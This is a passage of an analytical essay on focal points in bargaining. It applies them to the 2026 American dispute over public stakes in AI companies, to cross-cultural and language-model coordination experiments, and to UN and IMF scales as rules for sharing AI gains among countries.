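The other party's choice depends on the probability q that the first party claims $75. Claiming $50 earns the other party $50(1 − q) on average, while claiming $25 always earns $25, so it should claim $25 if q is above 1/2. A campaign for the 75–25 rule therefore has to be public, because someone who privately agrees that the rule has merit will still claim $50 if they expect the first party to settle for half.

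People can sincerely promote a rule that favours them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of the evidence, describes a study in which people judged what someone should earn for ten hours' work if another person had earned $25 for seven. Equal pay would give the person who worked ten hours $25, and equal hourly pay would give them $35.71. Those who imagined they had worked seven hours were more inclined to favour equal pay.

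Babcock and Loewenstein also described experiments in which pairs bargained over a lawsuit. When people knew which side they were on before reading the case, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. A person who has read the evidence as an advocate may honestly think that the other side must see things the same way. In the $100 example, both parties would then overestimate their chances and insist.

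### The American dispute over a public stake

American politicians and AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing in public over how much of the companies the public should own. Many of their proposals were also attempts to establish what share would count as normal.

On 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public had a claim to the wealth from AI models because the companies had built them from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment.

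Altman asked to meet Sanders that week, and they talked for nearly an hour. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) cites people who knew about the conversation as saying that Altman rejected the 50 percent but wanted to work with Sanders on the general idea. Sanders, however, said in an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman "was not enthusiastic".

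On 5 June President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies, and that he had spoken to all of them. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, also relays a report that Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. Even so, the president's remarks surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Later that month Trump said of a stake's effect on the American people, "It would make 'em rich" (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He named no percentage in any of these remarks.

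Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. Fortune reports that it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from the rest so that the public could own half of it. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the voting shares and could use them to block decisions it thought harmful.

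On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. The talks were "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic instead suggested that the government widen access to existing capital accounts, which hold investments for individuals, and let these accounts own stakes in AI companies. The accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic recommended the change if AI pushed unemployment to about 5 percent, and mentioned sovereign wealth funds only as a possibility for a world of unprecedented unemployment. In October, however, the company made its own pledge of 5 percent.

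| Proposal | Public share | How the companies would part with it | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Compulsory tax, paid in stock | A federal fund with voting rights |
| Trump's remarks | Not stated | A "partnership" | The American public |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Donation | The government, perhaps for a public fund or individual accounts |
| Anthropic's policy framework | Not stated | No transfer specified | Individual accounts |
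| Anthropic's pledge | 5% | Donation | A public benefit fund |

### A tax, a gift or a partnership

The parties used different words for what could be the same transaction. Sanders called it a tax, which suggests that the public is collecting what it is owed and that nobody may opt out. OpenAI spoke of donating shares, which would let the company decide how much to give. Trump called it a partnership, in which the public would join the companies, but that leaves open who contributes what.

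David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's AI adviser, tried to change the question. He joked that he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened people with talk of mass job losses. But he opposed it because he feared that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that officials could then use AI to watch people, rewrite history and enforce political conformity. He cited central bank digital currencies and China's social credit system as precedents.

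Sacks's objection is largely about control, so it applies much more strongly to holding half the votes than to holding shares in individual accounts. A critic who persuades people to think about control therefore helps determine which rule they choose, even without proposing one.

Others objected that a public stake would distort the government's judgement. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that ownership would entangle companies' profits and valuations with the public interest. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, a safety rule that cut its value by a tenth would cost a 5 percent owner $6.25 billion and a 50 percent owner $62.5 billion. Axios makes a similar point about OpenAI, which was waiting for the White House to decide when it could release its most powerful models widely. The stake and regulation were on the same agenda, so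 a gift of shares could easily look like payment for lighter regulation. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

Other people suggested taxing AI companies' use of computing or taking a percentage of their pre-tax income. Some of these ideas may be better than a public stake, but each gives supporters of public ownership something else to disagree about, which helps anyone who would rather keep the existing division.

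### Why 50, $1,000 and 5

Sanders's argument that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge supports giving the public some share, but it supports 40 or 60 percent as well as it supports half. Half has the advantages of an equal split between the public and everyone else, and it also suits his aim of control. He wanted the government to have as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block decisions. A stake of 49 percent would be worth nearly as much money but would be harder to explain.

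The other numbers are calculated from the 50 percent and some estimates. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders put the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies' AI businesses were worth about $14 trillion. At OpenAI's valuation at the time, half of the company would have made up only about 6 percent of the fund. The total therefore depends mostly on other companies, including some whose AI business has no market price of its own.

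Sanders's office then assumed a yearly dividend of 5 percent, or $350 billion. Shared among about 340 million people, that comes to $1,029 each. A 4 percent dividend would have come to $824 each, and a 3 percent dividend, the share that Norway spends from its fund, to $618. Five is the lowest whole percentage that takes the cheque past $1,000, a more memorable number. It is unclear whether AI companies could pay such a dividend, since many are still spending heavily to grow.

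The office also claimed that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true only in that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares. If share prices halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and could pay people only half as much.

The size of each person's cheque is a good statistic for someone proposing a large stake. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave up 5 percent instead, each person would get about $103 a year by the same calculation. OpenAI's shares alone would provide about $6 of that. Someone defending the smaller stake would do better to cite the $42.6 billion.

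OpenAI's reasons for choosing 5 percent are less clear. The number is small and round, and a stake that size would leave control with the existing owners. It was the top of the range in OpenAI's talks with the White House. Those talks began well before Sanders named 50 percent, so his demand probably wasn't the origin of the idea, though it may have helped push the company to the top of its range or made 5 percent look modest.

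### Choosing a precedent

Sanders cited the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, and public pension funds that already own shares. He also cited his opponents. Trump had ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, and Sanders wrote that leading AI companies had endorsed the idea too. Citing opponents is a shrewd way to make a rule look obvious, because people find it hard to reject a suggestion they seem to have made.

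"Endorsed" was too strong, at least for Anthropic, whose *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) had presented its proposals as ideas that "merit further study". Sanders's precedents support having a fund but not his way of filling it, because none of them involved a government taking half of a private company's stock. Schena (2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests a state's surplus revenue, which the bill would not do. Cameron says the comparison with Norway and Alaska does not fit.

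Trump himself had set a precedent with the government's stake in Intel. That stake was voluntary and much smaller than half, so it suits people who favour a negotiated deal. It had also been profitable. Axios reported in July that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, which would have made the government's $8.9 billion investment worth close to $45 billion. But the government acquired those shares under an existing law on chip subsidies, and a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress.

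Anthropic could build on the Trump accounts, which WNYC's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?* describes as retirement-style accounts for citizen children born between 2025 and 2028. Trump may like a plan that expands accounts named after him. Axios reports that OpenAI's shares could end up in the same accounts.

### What 69 percent of Americans supported

In July, according to the trading platform Webull, Sanders posted on X that 69 percent of Americans supported "my bill". A figure like that can change what people expect of one another, because voters and politicians who thought the idea eccentric may now think most people accept it.

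The number came from a survey of 1,690 American adults that the polling firm Verasight ran from 18 to 29 June. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), the firm randomly gave each person one of two questions. Both asked about legislation that would require AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Only one named Sanders as the legislation's author.

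| | Without Sanders's name | With Sanders's name |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Sanders thus cited the result of the question that did not name him as support for his bill. The correct figure for a bill that people knew to be his was 64 percent, still a large majority. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample. If half the respondents saw each question, the margin for each result is about 4 points, so chance could account for the overall gap of 5. The fall among Republicans is larger and fits the idea that people judge a rule partly by who suggests it. Sanders's name also seems to have pleased some people, since Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* notes that strong support was 3 points higher in the version that named him.

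The wording favoured the proposal in other ways. "A fund owned by the American public" probably sounds better than a tax or a government stake, and the question as quoted did not mention the commission or its votes.

Verasight asked about only one percentage, 50. Someone who would support any public stake could say yes to that, and so could someone who would have preferred 20 percent. The poll therefore shows that many Americans would accept half, but not that they would choose half unprompted. Verasight also didn't ask what people expected others to accept, which is what matters for a focal point. It finished the survey before the Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer, so few respondents would have had 5 percent in mind as the alternative.

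The same survey suggests that AI companies would struggle to act as mediators. Only 9 percent of respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they mainly served the companies. People might be just as suspicious of a percentage that OpenAI recommends.

### Where the dispute stood in December

In October, politicians and think tanks were still discussing an AI wealth fund, as Cameron wrote. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI and the White House had signed an agreement or that Congress had passed Sanders's bill.

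Trump, Sanders, Altman and Anthropic had all come to support some way for ordinary Americans to own part of the AI companies, but they had moved no closer on how large that part should be. Sanders's bill still set the share at 50 percent, and nobody prominent had proposed the midpoint or anything near it.

The companies agreed more with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named 5 percent, though Anthropic had first favoured a policy with no fixed percentage. But a donation to the government and a pledge to a public benefit fund give different people control of the shares, so the two companies had agreed on a number but not on a rule. If a third company also gave 5 percent, the number would be harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

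Most of this bargaining was explicit, and only the companies' dealings with one another and with the public were largely tacit. A company that wanted 5 percent to become normal had a practical reason to act early, because it could give shares to a fund of its choosing without waiting for Congress.

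## Whether different cultures and AI models find the same rule obvious

Months of argument have made 5 and 50 percent familiar in Washington, but officials in New Delhi or Beijing may have different ideas about what share is normal. A rule that is obvious in only one country cannot serve as a focal point between countries. AI models raise the same problem, since governments and companies may ask them for advice or let them bargain for them.

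### Thirty cents each, or fifty and twenty

In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) studied over 1,000 people online, most of them in India or the United States. Two players each chose one of three outcomes and got nothing unless their choices matched.

| Outcome | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Favours the first player | 50 cents | 20 cents |
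| Favours the second player | 20 cents | 50 cents |

Each unequal outcome is worth 70 cents in total, and the equal one is worth 60. But two strangers have no obvious way to decide who should get the 50 cents. If each picks one of the unequal outcomes at random, they match half the time and average 17.5 cents each.

Most players chose the equal outcome, which paid each player 30 cents, according to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release about the study. Players in India were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal outcome, which paid one player 50 cents and the other 20, and sometimes did so even when they got the smaller share. Matthew Jackson said he would be "willing to settle for the 20" if he thought the other person was going for an unequal split. Settling for 20 cents earns more on average than choosing equality if the partner is more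 than 1.5 times as likely to go for the 50 cents as to choose the equal outcome.

When the researchers prompted people to choose an unequal outcome, the Indian participants responded more strongly than the Americans. The same prompt can therefore make an outcome more prominent in one country than in another.

Players matched significantly more often, and earned significantly more, with partners from their own population, and they were better at predicting what those partners would do. Indian players usually foresaw that other Indians would choose an unequal outcome, but they wrongly expected Americans to do so too. Americans expected Indians to play the way Americans did. *Collectivism-individualism*, a study of culture and tacit coordination, attributes such effects to preconceptions shared within a culture. Asking "What would I find obvious?" is a good way to predict someone with the same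 preconceptions, but it can mislead people about everyone else.

### What two groups lose by differing

Some loss is unavoidable when two groups have different habits. Suppose that officials in two countries choose among the same three division rules in these proportions:

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 80% | 45% |
| Shares in proportion to contributions | 15% | 45% |
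| Existing shares | 5% | 10% |

Two officials from A match with probability 0.67, and two from B with probability 0.42. One from each country match with probability 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.43. In general, if p and q are the proportions choosing each rule in the two countries, the match probability across countries falls short of the average within them by

½[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²].

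This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two groups choose in identical proportions. In the example it is about 0.11. But the loss may fall on only one group. Officials from B match foreigners slightly more often than they match each other, so they might not notice any cultural difference, while officials from A would find foreigners much less predictable than their own colleagues.

Governments dividing the gains from AI could make the same mistake as Jackson and Xing's players, and each could then take the other's sincere proposal for a bargaining ploy. But the players were strangers choosing for a few cents, whereas governments have embassies and can ask each other what they expect. The experiment also doesn't show that India and the United States have entirely separate focal points, since the equal outcome was the most popular overall. The two groups may also have differed in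 age, income or how much 30 cents meant to them, so the results don't isolate the effect of culture.

Other experiments suggest that nationality alone is a poor predictor of how people will play. Adriani and Pompeo (2021) compared participants in India and Norway who knew whether their partner was a man or a woman. In India, participants with less education, mainly women, played more aggressively against a woman. In Norway, highly educated men played more aggressively against a man. Highly educated Indians ignored their partner's gender, and negotiators are more likely to resemble them than the average citizen.

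Mixing cultures can even help people coordinate. Camera, Gilmore and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, had Chinese and American participants play a stag hunt, in which a risky choice is best for both players, but only if both make it. Americans, especially women, took the risk more often with a Chinese partner, although Chinese men took it less often with an American. Players in a stag hunt agree on the best outcome and only have to trust each other to choose it, whereas people dividing a gain usually also disagree about which outcome is best.

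### When the players rank the options differently

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, sketch a proof that players with different ideas of salience may have no focal point in common. They give each of the two players a salience function, S₁ and S₂, which scores every equilibrium by how much it stands out to that player. A focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score.

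If both players score equilibria with the same function, they can disagree only when two equilibria tie for first place. Adding the same small random amounts to both players' scores would break the tie, because the chance of another exact tie is zero. A coin toss that both can see would also break it.

Suppose that the functions differ and there are two equilibria, a and b. The first player finds a much more obvious than b, so S₁(a) is far above S₁(b), while the second player finds b much more obvious than a. Small random additions to the scores can't close such large gaps. If each player chooses what seems most obvious, they fail to match, however well they reason from their own scores.

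Different functions don't always cause this problem, because the players only need to agree on which equilibrium ranks first. Symmetry can make them agree, as when two strangers split $100 evenly. But when several options are each unique in some way, the players must also agree on which one is most obvious.

Countries dividing a gain often have more than one obvious way to split it equally. If one country has four times as many people as another, equal shares per country give a 50–50 split, and equal shares per person give 80–20. Only the 50–50 split stays the same when the countries swap places, but only the 80–20 split treats every person alike, so the governments still have to decide whether to count countries or people.

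### How well models match

Aharon and colleagues tested what stands out to language models by giving more than 20 of them the matching questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. Depending on the task, they had to pick an option, guess a partner's choice, or coordinate with the partner.

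The researchers scored each group by its match probability multiplied by the number of options. Choosing at random scores about 1, and with five options a perfect score is 5. The table gives average scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In the "culture" prompt, the researchers told a model, for example, that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham.

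| Questions and task | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The models' advantage over people was largest when neither was trying to coordinate. On the Nottingham questions, trying to coordinate raised people's scores from 1.20 to 2.18 but Llama's only from 2.21 to 2.50. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from being alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates likeness from skill by having a model and an identical copy each name a city. The model wins by matching the copy in one version and by differing from it in another, so similar habits help only in the first.

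When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions, both at guessing and at coordinating. The researchers write that people did better on these questions even when all the models came from one family, but their averages for Llama contradict this.

### Saturday night and the only prime number

The models did worst on questions where people drew on everyday experience:

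| Options | What people mostly chose | What models tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two different answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first in the list |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

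People scored 4.33 on the question about prizes, so two of them would match about 87 percent of the time. The models scored 2.71, or about 54 percent.

With the culture prompt, the models nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74. The prompt didn't help them with the Florida question. When the researchers told them to choose the option most different from the rest, they mostly chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Their coordination score was then 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But a person who chooses Florida and a model that chooses Ontario win nothing, so two groups can be equally good at coordinating internally and still fail to coordinate with each other.

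Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the Nottingham coordination questions, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone, which is about 17 percentage points when a question has five options. The culture prompt reduced the drop to 0.49. On the Amsterdam questions, it reduced the drop from 0.54 to 0.09. The drop must have been larger for pairs of one person and one model, because the mixed group also contained pairs of two people and pairs of two models.

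The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The ordinary instructions described the partner as another language model, whereas the people in Bardsley's experiments were trying to match other people. The culture prompt both changed the partner and mentioned a place, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

More reasoning didn't reliably help models match their partners. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option in the list, which is a poor way to match a partner who sees the list in a different order. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, even though 2000 occurs to people sooner.

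On the Nottingham questions, the models also leaned towards options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of cues. A model with this tendency might suggest the midpoint between two offers too readily, though none of these questions involved offers. The tendency to take the first option could also matter, because whoever writes the list of proposals decides which comes first.

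### Models at the bargaining table

Aharon and colleagues also had models play a version of the bargaining table, in which players divide discs that lie at different distances from them. Each player assigned every disc to one side or the other. If the two agreed, that side got the disc's value. If they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. The human choices came from 93 students in an earlier experiment. These are the total payoffs over all the games:

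| How the first player chose | How the second player chose | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| A language model | A person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gave each disc to the nearer player | A person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claimed every disc | A person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Claimed every disc | Claimed every disc | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

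The discs must have been worth 104 in all, since two players who claim everything each lose a fifth of the discs' value. Two people together collected about half of that total, and a person and a model together collected about 58 percent. The model earned more than a person in the same position, and its partner also earned more than someone playing with another person.

The strategy of claiming every disc did even better against these students, because they often gave way. A party that cared only about its own payoff might therefore prefer a greedier bargainer, but if both parties sent one, both would lose heavily. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff didn't make it bargain like that. With that instruction, the average payoff of GPT-oss-120B fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3.

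Using a larger model mostly helped the person on the other side. With ordinary instructions, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 on average, but the person earned 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one. Averaged over the two sizes, increasing reasoning from low to high raised the model's payoff only from 28.2 to 29.0 and left the person's almost unchanged.

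These payoffs don't show how often the models would choose an equal split of money, since a player can earn them by choosing based on distance. The students also made their choices before the models were involved, and people might bargain differently if they knew they were facing an AI.

The main results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which are far less capable than the best models available in December 2026. Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but less extensively. Newer models may know more about what people find obvious, but they could still disagree with people more often if they are also better at finding clever reasons for unusual answers.

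### When a model advises the parties

A model that gives everyone similar advice could create a focal point almost by accident. Suppose that in each of two governments, 60 percent of officials would choose equal shares, 30 percent would choose shares in proportion to contributions, and 10 percent would keep existing shares. Now suppose the officials can consult a model that recommends proportional shares 90 percent of the time and equal shares the other 10 percent.

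| Who follows the model | Match probability |
|---|---|
| Neither government | 46% |
| Only one government | 33% |
| Both governments, asking separately | 82% |

The model helps only if both governments use it, and each would want to know that the other was using it before relying on its answer. If they consulted different models, such as an American one and a Chinese one, they could lose much of the benefit. Aharon and colleagues found that models matched better within a family than across families.

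The advice could also favour one party. Aharon and colleagues warn that people could use prompts like theirs to manipulate choices or make them more uniform, as well as to help people coordinate. AI companies train the models, and they would gain or lose from a decision about how to share the proceeds of AI. If a government asked OpenAI's model what stake the public should have and got 5 percent as the answer, it would have reason to ask a model that OpenAI didn't train.

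## The rules available for AI gains, compared

Even if every government agreed that AI companies should give away 5 percent of their shares, they would still have to decide how much each country gets. Hardly any public proposal from 2025 or 2026 includes a formula for this. Bernie Sanders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all proposed sharing the gains with Americans. The Windfall Clause had a schedule for what companies would pay, but no rule for which countries would get the money. Governments would probably have to borrow a rule they already use to divide something else.

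### Six rules and five parties

Two international organisations already have suitable tables. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) lists the share of the UN's regular budget that each of its 193 members must pay from 2025 to 2027. The IMF, or International Monetary Fund, publishes its members' quotas, which are the sums they subscribe to the fund. Here is what five parties would get if governments used these tables or one of four simpler rules to divide the AI gains, in percent:

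| Rule | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 84.5 |
| Population | 4.2 | 17.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 | 55.3 |
| GDP | 26.1 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 3.5 | 35.8 |
| AI computing power | About 75 | About 15 | Part of the last 10 | Part of the last 10 | Part of the last 10 |
| UN scale | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 |
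| IMF quotas | 17.4 | 6.4 | 26.2 | 2.8 | 47.2 |

The population and GDP rows use UN and IMF estimates for 2025, with GDP converted at market exchange rates. The computing power row is much rougher because no official body counts it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the large AI computing clusters on its list, and China about 15 percent. It estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

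Each of the five parties does best under a different rule, and none does best under GDP. The United States would get the most from computing power, China from the UN scale, the EU from the IMF quotas, India from population, and the other 163 countries together from equal shares per state.

Some parties would lose much more than others if they had to accept their second-choice rule. China's share would drop only from 20.0 to 17.2 percent, and the EU's from 26.2 to 22.2 percent. India's share would probably drop from 17.8 to 3.5 percent, and the United States' from about 75 to 26 percent.

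GDP could be a compromise, since it is the second choice of the United States and probably of India, but it might not win a vote. If the five parties voted on the rules two at a time, each with one vote and each supporting whichever rule gave it more, GDP would beat the UN scale, the UN scale would beat population, and population would beat GDP, all by three votes to two. The winner could then depend on the order of the votes. Population's win over GDP depends on China's vote. China gets 17.2 percent by population and 16.6 by GDP, so a small revision to the statistics could reverse the result.

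The differences per person are even larger. If the countries shared $1 trillion, the population rule would give every country about $121 per resident. Under the UN scale, the United States would get about $633 per resident and India about $7.60. With equal shares per state, every country would get $5.2 billion, which is about $3.50 for each person in India and about $500,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 people in Tuvalu.

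### A scale for sharing a bill

The UN scale starts from each member's share of world income, averaged over recent years. The UN then makes deductions for debt and for low income per head. If a country's income per head is below the world average, the UN ignores a share of its income equal to 80 percent of the percentage shortfall. A country with half the average is 50 percent short, so the UN ignores 40 percent of its income and richer members make up the difference. The least developed countries each pay at most 0.01 percent of the budget, and no country pays more than 22 percent.

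These deductions help poor countries when the scale divides a bill, but would hurt them if governments used it to divide the AI gains. India has about 3.5 percent of world GDP but pays 1.1 percent of the UN budget, so it would get only 1.1 percent of the gains. Schelling's tax problem reversed in the same way when the tax became a refund.

The ceiling came out of a dispute in 1946, when the United States faced a bill for 49.89 percent of the budget. According to a United Nations record of a later debate, the Americans thought no member should pay more than 25 percent, but offered 33.33 because the war had devastated other countries. Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued that an organisation of "sovereign equals" should consider more than its members' capacity to pay, according to a telegram from the American delegation (Austin, 1946). The negotiators discussed 40.27 percent for the first year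 and 39 for the second, then agreed on 39.89 for both, exactly ten percentage points below the original figure.

The Americans later got their 25 percent ceiling. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered it to 22 percent because Congress had set conditions for paying what the United States owed the UN (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

Members still argue about the scale, partly because a cut for one of them raises the bill for the rest. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Push for Fundamental Changes to the United Nations Scale* argues that most members have little reason to restrain spending when they pay so little of it. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points in the latest revision. Russia unexpectedly demanded a vote in committee, but the scale passed by 151 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Agreement on the scale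 does not guarantee payment, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* reports that President Trump has reduced American funding in his second term.

The scale has wide support as a way to split the UN's costs, but governments might not accept it for the AI gains. The UN's regular budget is only a few billion dollars a year, so one percentage point costs a country tens of millions. With $1 trillion to share, a point would be worth $10 billion. A government that doesn't dispute a point now would then have good reason to reopen the whole calculation.

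### A formula made to fit the answer

The IMF's first quotas came before the formula that was supposed to produce them. Ariel Buira, in *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, quotes a memoir by Raymond Mikesell, the economist who did the calculations. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury asked him for a formula based on countries' gold and dollar holdings, national income and trade. White also told him that the formula should give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again.

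Mikesell chose weights that gave roughly these figures. When delegates from other countries asked how he had done it, he talked for twenty minutes without revealing the formula. The IMF staff paper *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001) says the weights reflected "preconceived notions" about the members' relative economic size.

The current formula dates from 2008. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, give it as

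calculated quota share = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95.

Y is GDP, O is openness to trade and other current payments, V is how much a country's receipts and capital flows vary, and R is its official reserves. The exponent narrows the gap between large and small countries. If one country's combined score is 100 times another's, its calculated quota is about 79 times as large.

Members mostly apply the formula to increases in quotas, so actual quotas can stay far from the calculated ones for decades. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques estimate that if members applied it to entire quotas, China's voting share would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent and the American share would fall to 13.99 percent. The United States would then lose its veto over decisions that need 85 percent of the votes. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) points out that adopting a new formula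 is one of those decisions, so the countries with the most to lose can block it.

In the latest review, which ended in 2023, members avoided the problem by raising every quota in the same proportion. The United States had still not ratified the increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). That month the IMF (2026) acknowledged that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own principles, and said they had agreed to work on a new one. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reports that in September the finance chiefs of the BRICS group of emerging economies again asked for a stronger voice, citing their growing share of world output. China now pays 20 percent of the UN's regular budget but has only 6.4 percent of the IMF's quotas.

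Exact ties in the IMF's quota table show that governments also settle disputes over rank by making rivals equal. Buira describes a review that gave Germany and Japan the same quota, although Japan's economy was twice as large. China's quota later matched Canada's to the last decimal place. France and Britain still had identical quotas in July 2025, at 20,155.1 million in the IMF's unit of account. A formula with four variables would almost never produce an exact tie, so governments presumably negotiated these.

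Despite its faults, the IMF's table has one advantage over the UN's, which is that governments already use it to share out a benefit. The IMF creates special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that governments can exchange for currency, and divides each general allocation according to quotas. By July 2025 it had allocated SDRs worth about $895 billion, of which the United States had received 17.4 percent and India 2.5 percent. A country that spends its SDRs pays interest on them, so they are more like cheap credit than a gift. Still, a government that proposed sharing the AI gains by quota could point to something finance ministries already do.

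### Four tests

A rule works better as a focal point if it gives a single answer once named, if everyone can check the figures, and if each party expects the others to think of it. A rule that heavily favours one party works less well, because conflict of interest can stop people from using even an obvious answer. The table roughly rates the six rules on these four tests.

| Rule | One answer once stated? | Can all parties check it? | Would others think of it? | Which party it favours |
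|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | Nearly | Yes | Very likely | Small states, heavily |
| Population | Nearly | Mostly | Very likely | India, heavily |
| GDP | No | Mostly | Very likely | Rich countries |
| AI computing power | No | No | Less likely | United States, very heavily |
| UN scale | Nearly | Yes | Mainly diplomats | China, slightly |
| IMF quotas | Nearly | Yes | Mainly finance officials | EU, slightly |

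GDP fails the first test because there are two common ways to compare it. At market exchange rates, the United States has about 26 percent of world output and China about 17. When adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's share is about 20 percent and the United States' about 15. Dividing the gains by GDP therefore doesn't settle which of the two gets more. The IMF's formula combines the two measures, weighting the first at 60 percent and the second at 40.

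Computing power is a worse basis for dividing the gains. Governments could count chips where they are installed or assign them to the country whose company owns them, so an American company's data centre in Ireland could count for either Ireland or the United States. They could also measure either the number of chips or how much work the chips can do. Owners often keep these figures secret, and they would have a reason to exaggerate them if each chip brought their government more money.

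The other rules are ambiguous in smaller ways. Equal shares per state give the EU 14 percent if each of its 27 members counts, but 0.6 percent if the EU counts as one. The UN has a second scale for peacekeeping, under which the United States paid about 26.2 percent and China 23.8 percent in 2025, according to the United Nations. An IMF rule could use either actual quotas or the ones the formula would give. The IMF's table also leaves out Cuba and North Korea, which belong to the UN, and includes Kosovo, which doesn't.

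Anyone can look up either organisation's table. The IMF (2025) also posts the data behind its formula for each member, so a government that distrusts the result can at least redo the arithmetic. Population figures are public too, though some countries go many years between censuses.

The third test is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what officials expect of other officials, and the coordination experiments haven't included officials. Schelling noticed that negotiators often fall back on simple measures, so officials may well expect one another to think of those. The two official tables are probably obvious only to people who work with them. If so, a country's choice could depend on whether it sent its foreign ministry or its finance ministry to the talks.

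Equal shares per state do best on the first three tests combined, and the two official tables tilt the least. But equal shares per state would give the United States about half a percent of gains that mostly arise there, and either official table would give India less than a sixth of what it would get if the gains were divided by population.

### Keeping what you own

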